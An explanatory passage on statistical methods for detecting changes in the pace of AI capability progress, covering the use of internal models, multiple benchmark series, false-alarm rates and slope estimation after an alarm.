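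Access to unreleased models can help evaluators detect a change considerably sooner. On a test of whether a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Mythos Preview scored 54.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, while an internal model, Model 2, scored 62.8%, according to thezvi. An outsider with only the first two scores would have seen a decline. Evaluators who add internal models should also include some from the baseline period and date all models by the end of their training, to avoid creating an artificial speed-up. METR's data include at least one internal model from 2022, according to The Indian Express.

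No single series is enough, since a flaw in one benchmark can look like a change of pace. The evaluators could keep separate sums for the ECI, time horizons and success on real research tasks, with a separate set for each major developer. More sums mean more false alarms. Four independent series would produce a false alarm about every five years with a limit of 4, or about every 14 years with a limit of 5. Data on training compute, staff numbers and spending on AI agents would help to explain an alarm but wouldn't trigger one.

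After an alarm, the evaluators should estimate the new slope only from models released later, because the earlier results probably triggered the alarm partly by chance. Eight such models over a year would give a standard error of 2.4 points a year. That is precise enough to distinguish a lasting halving of the pace from a one-time drop in scores, but not a 20% slowdown from no change.
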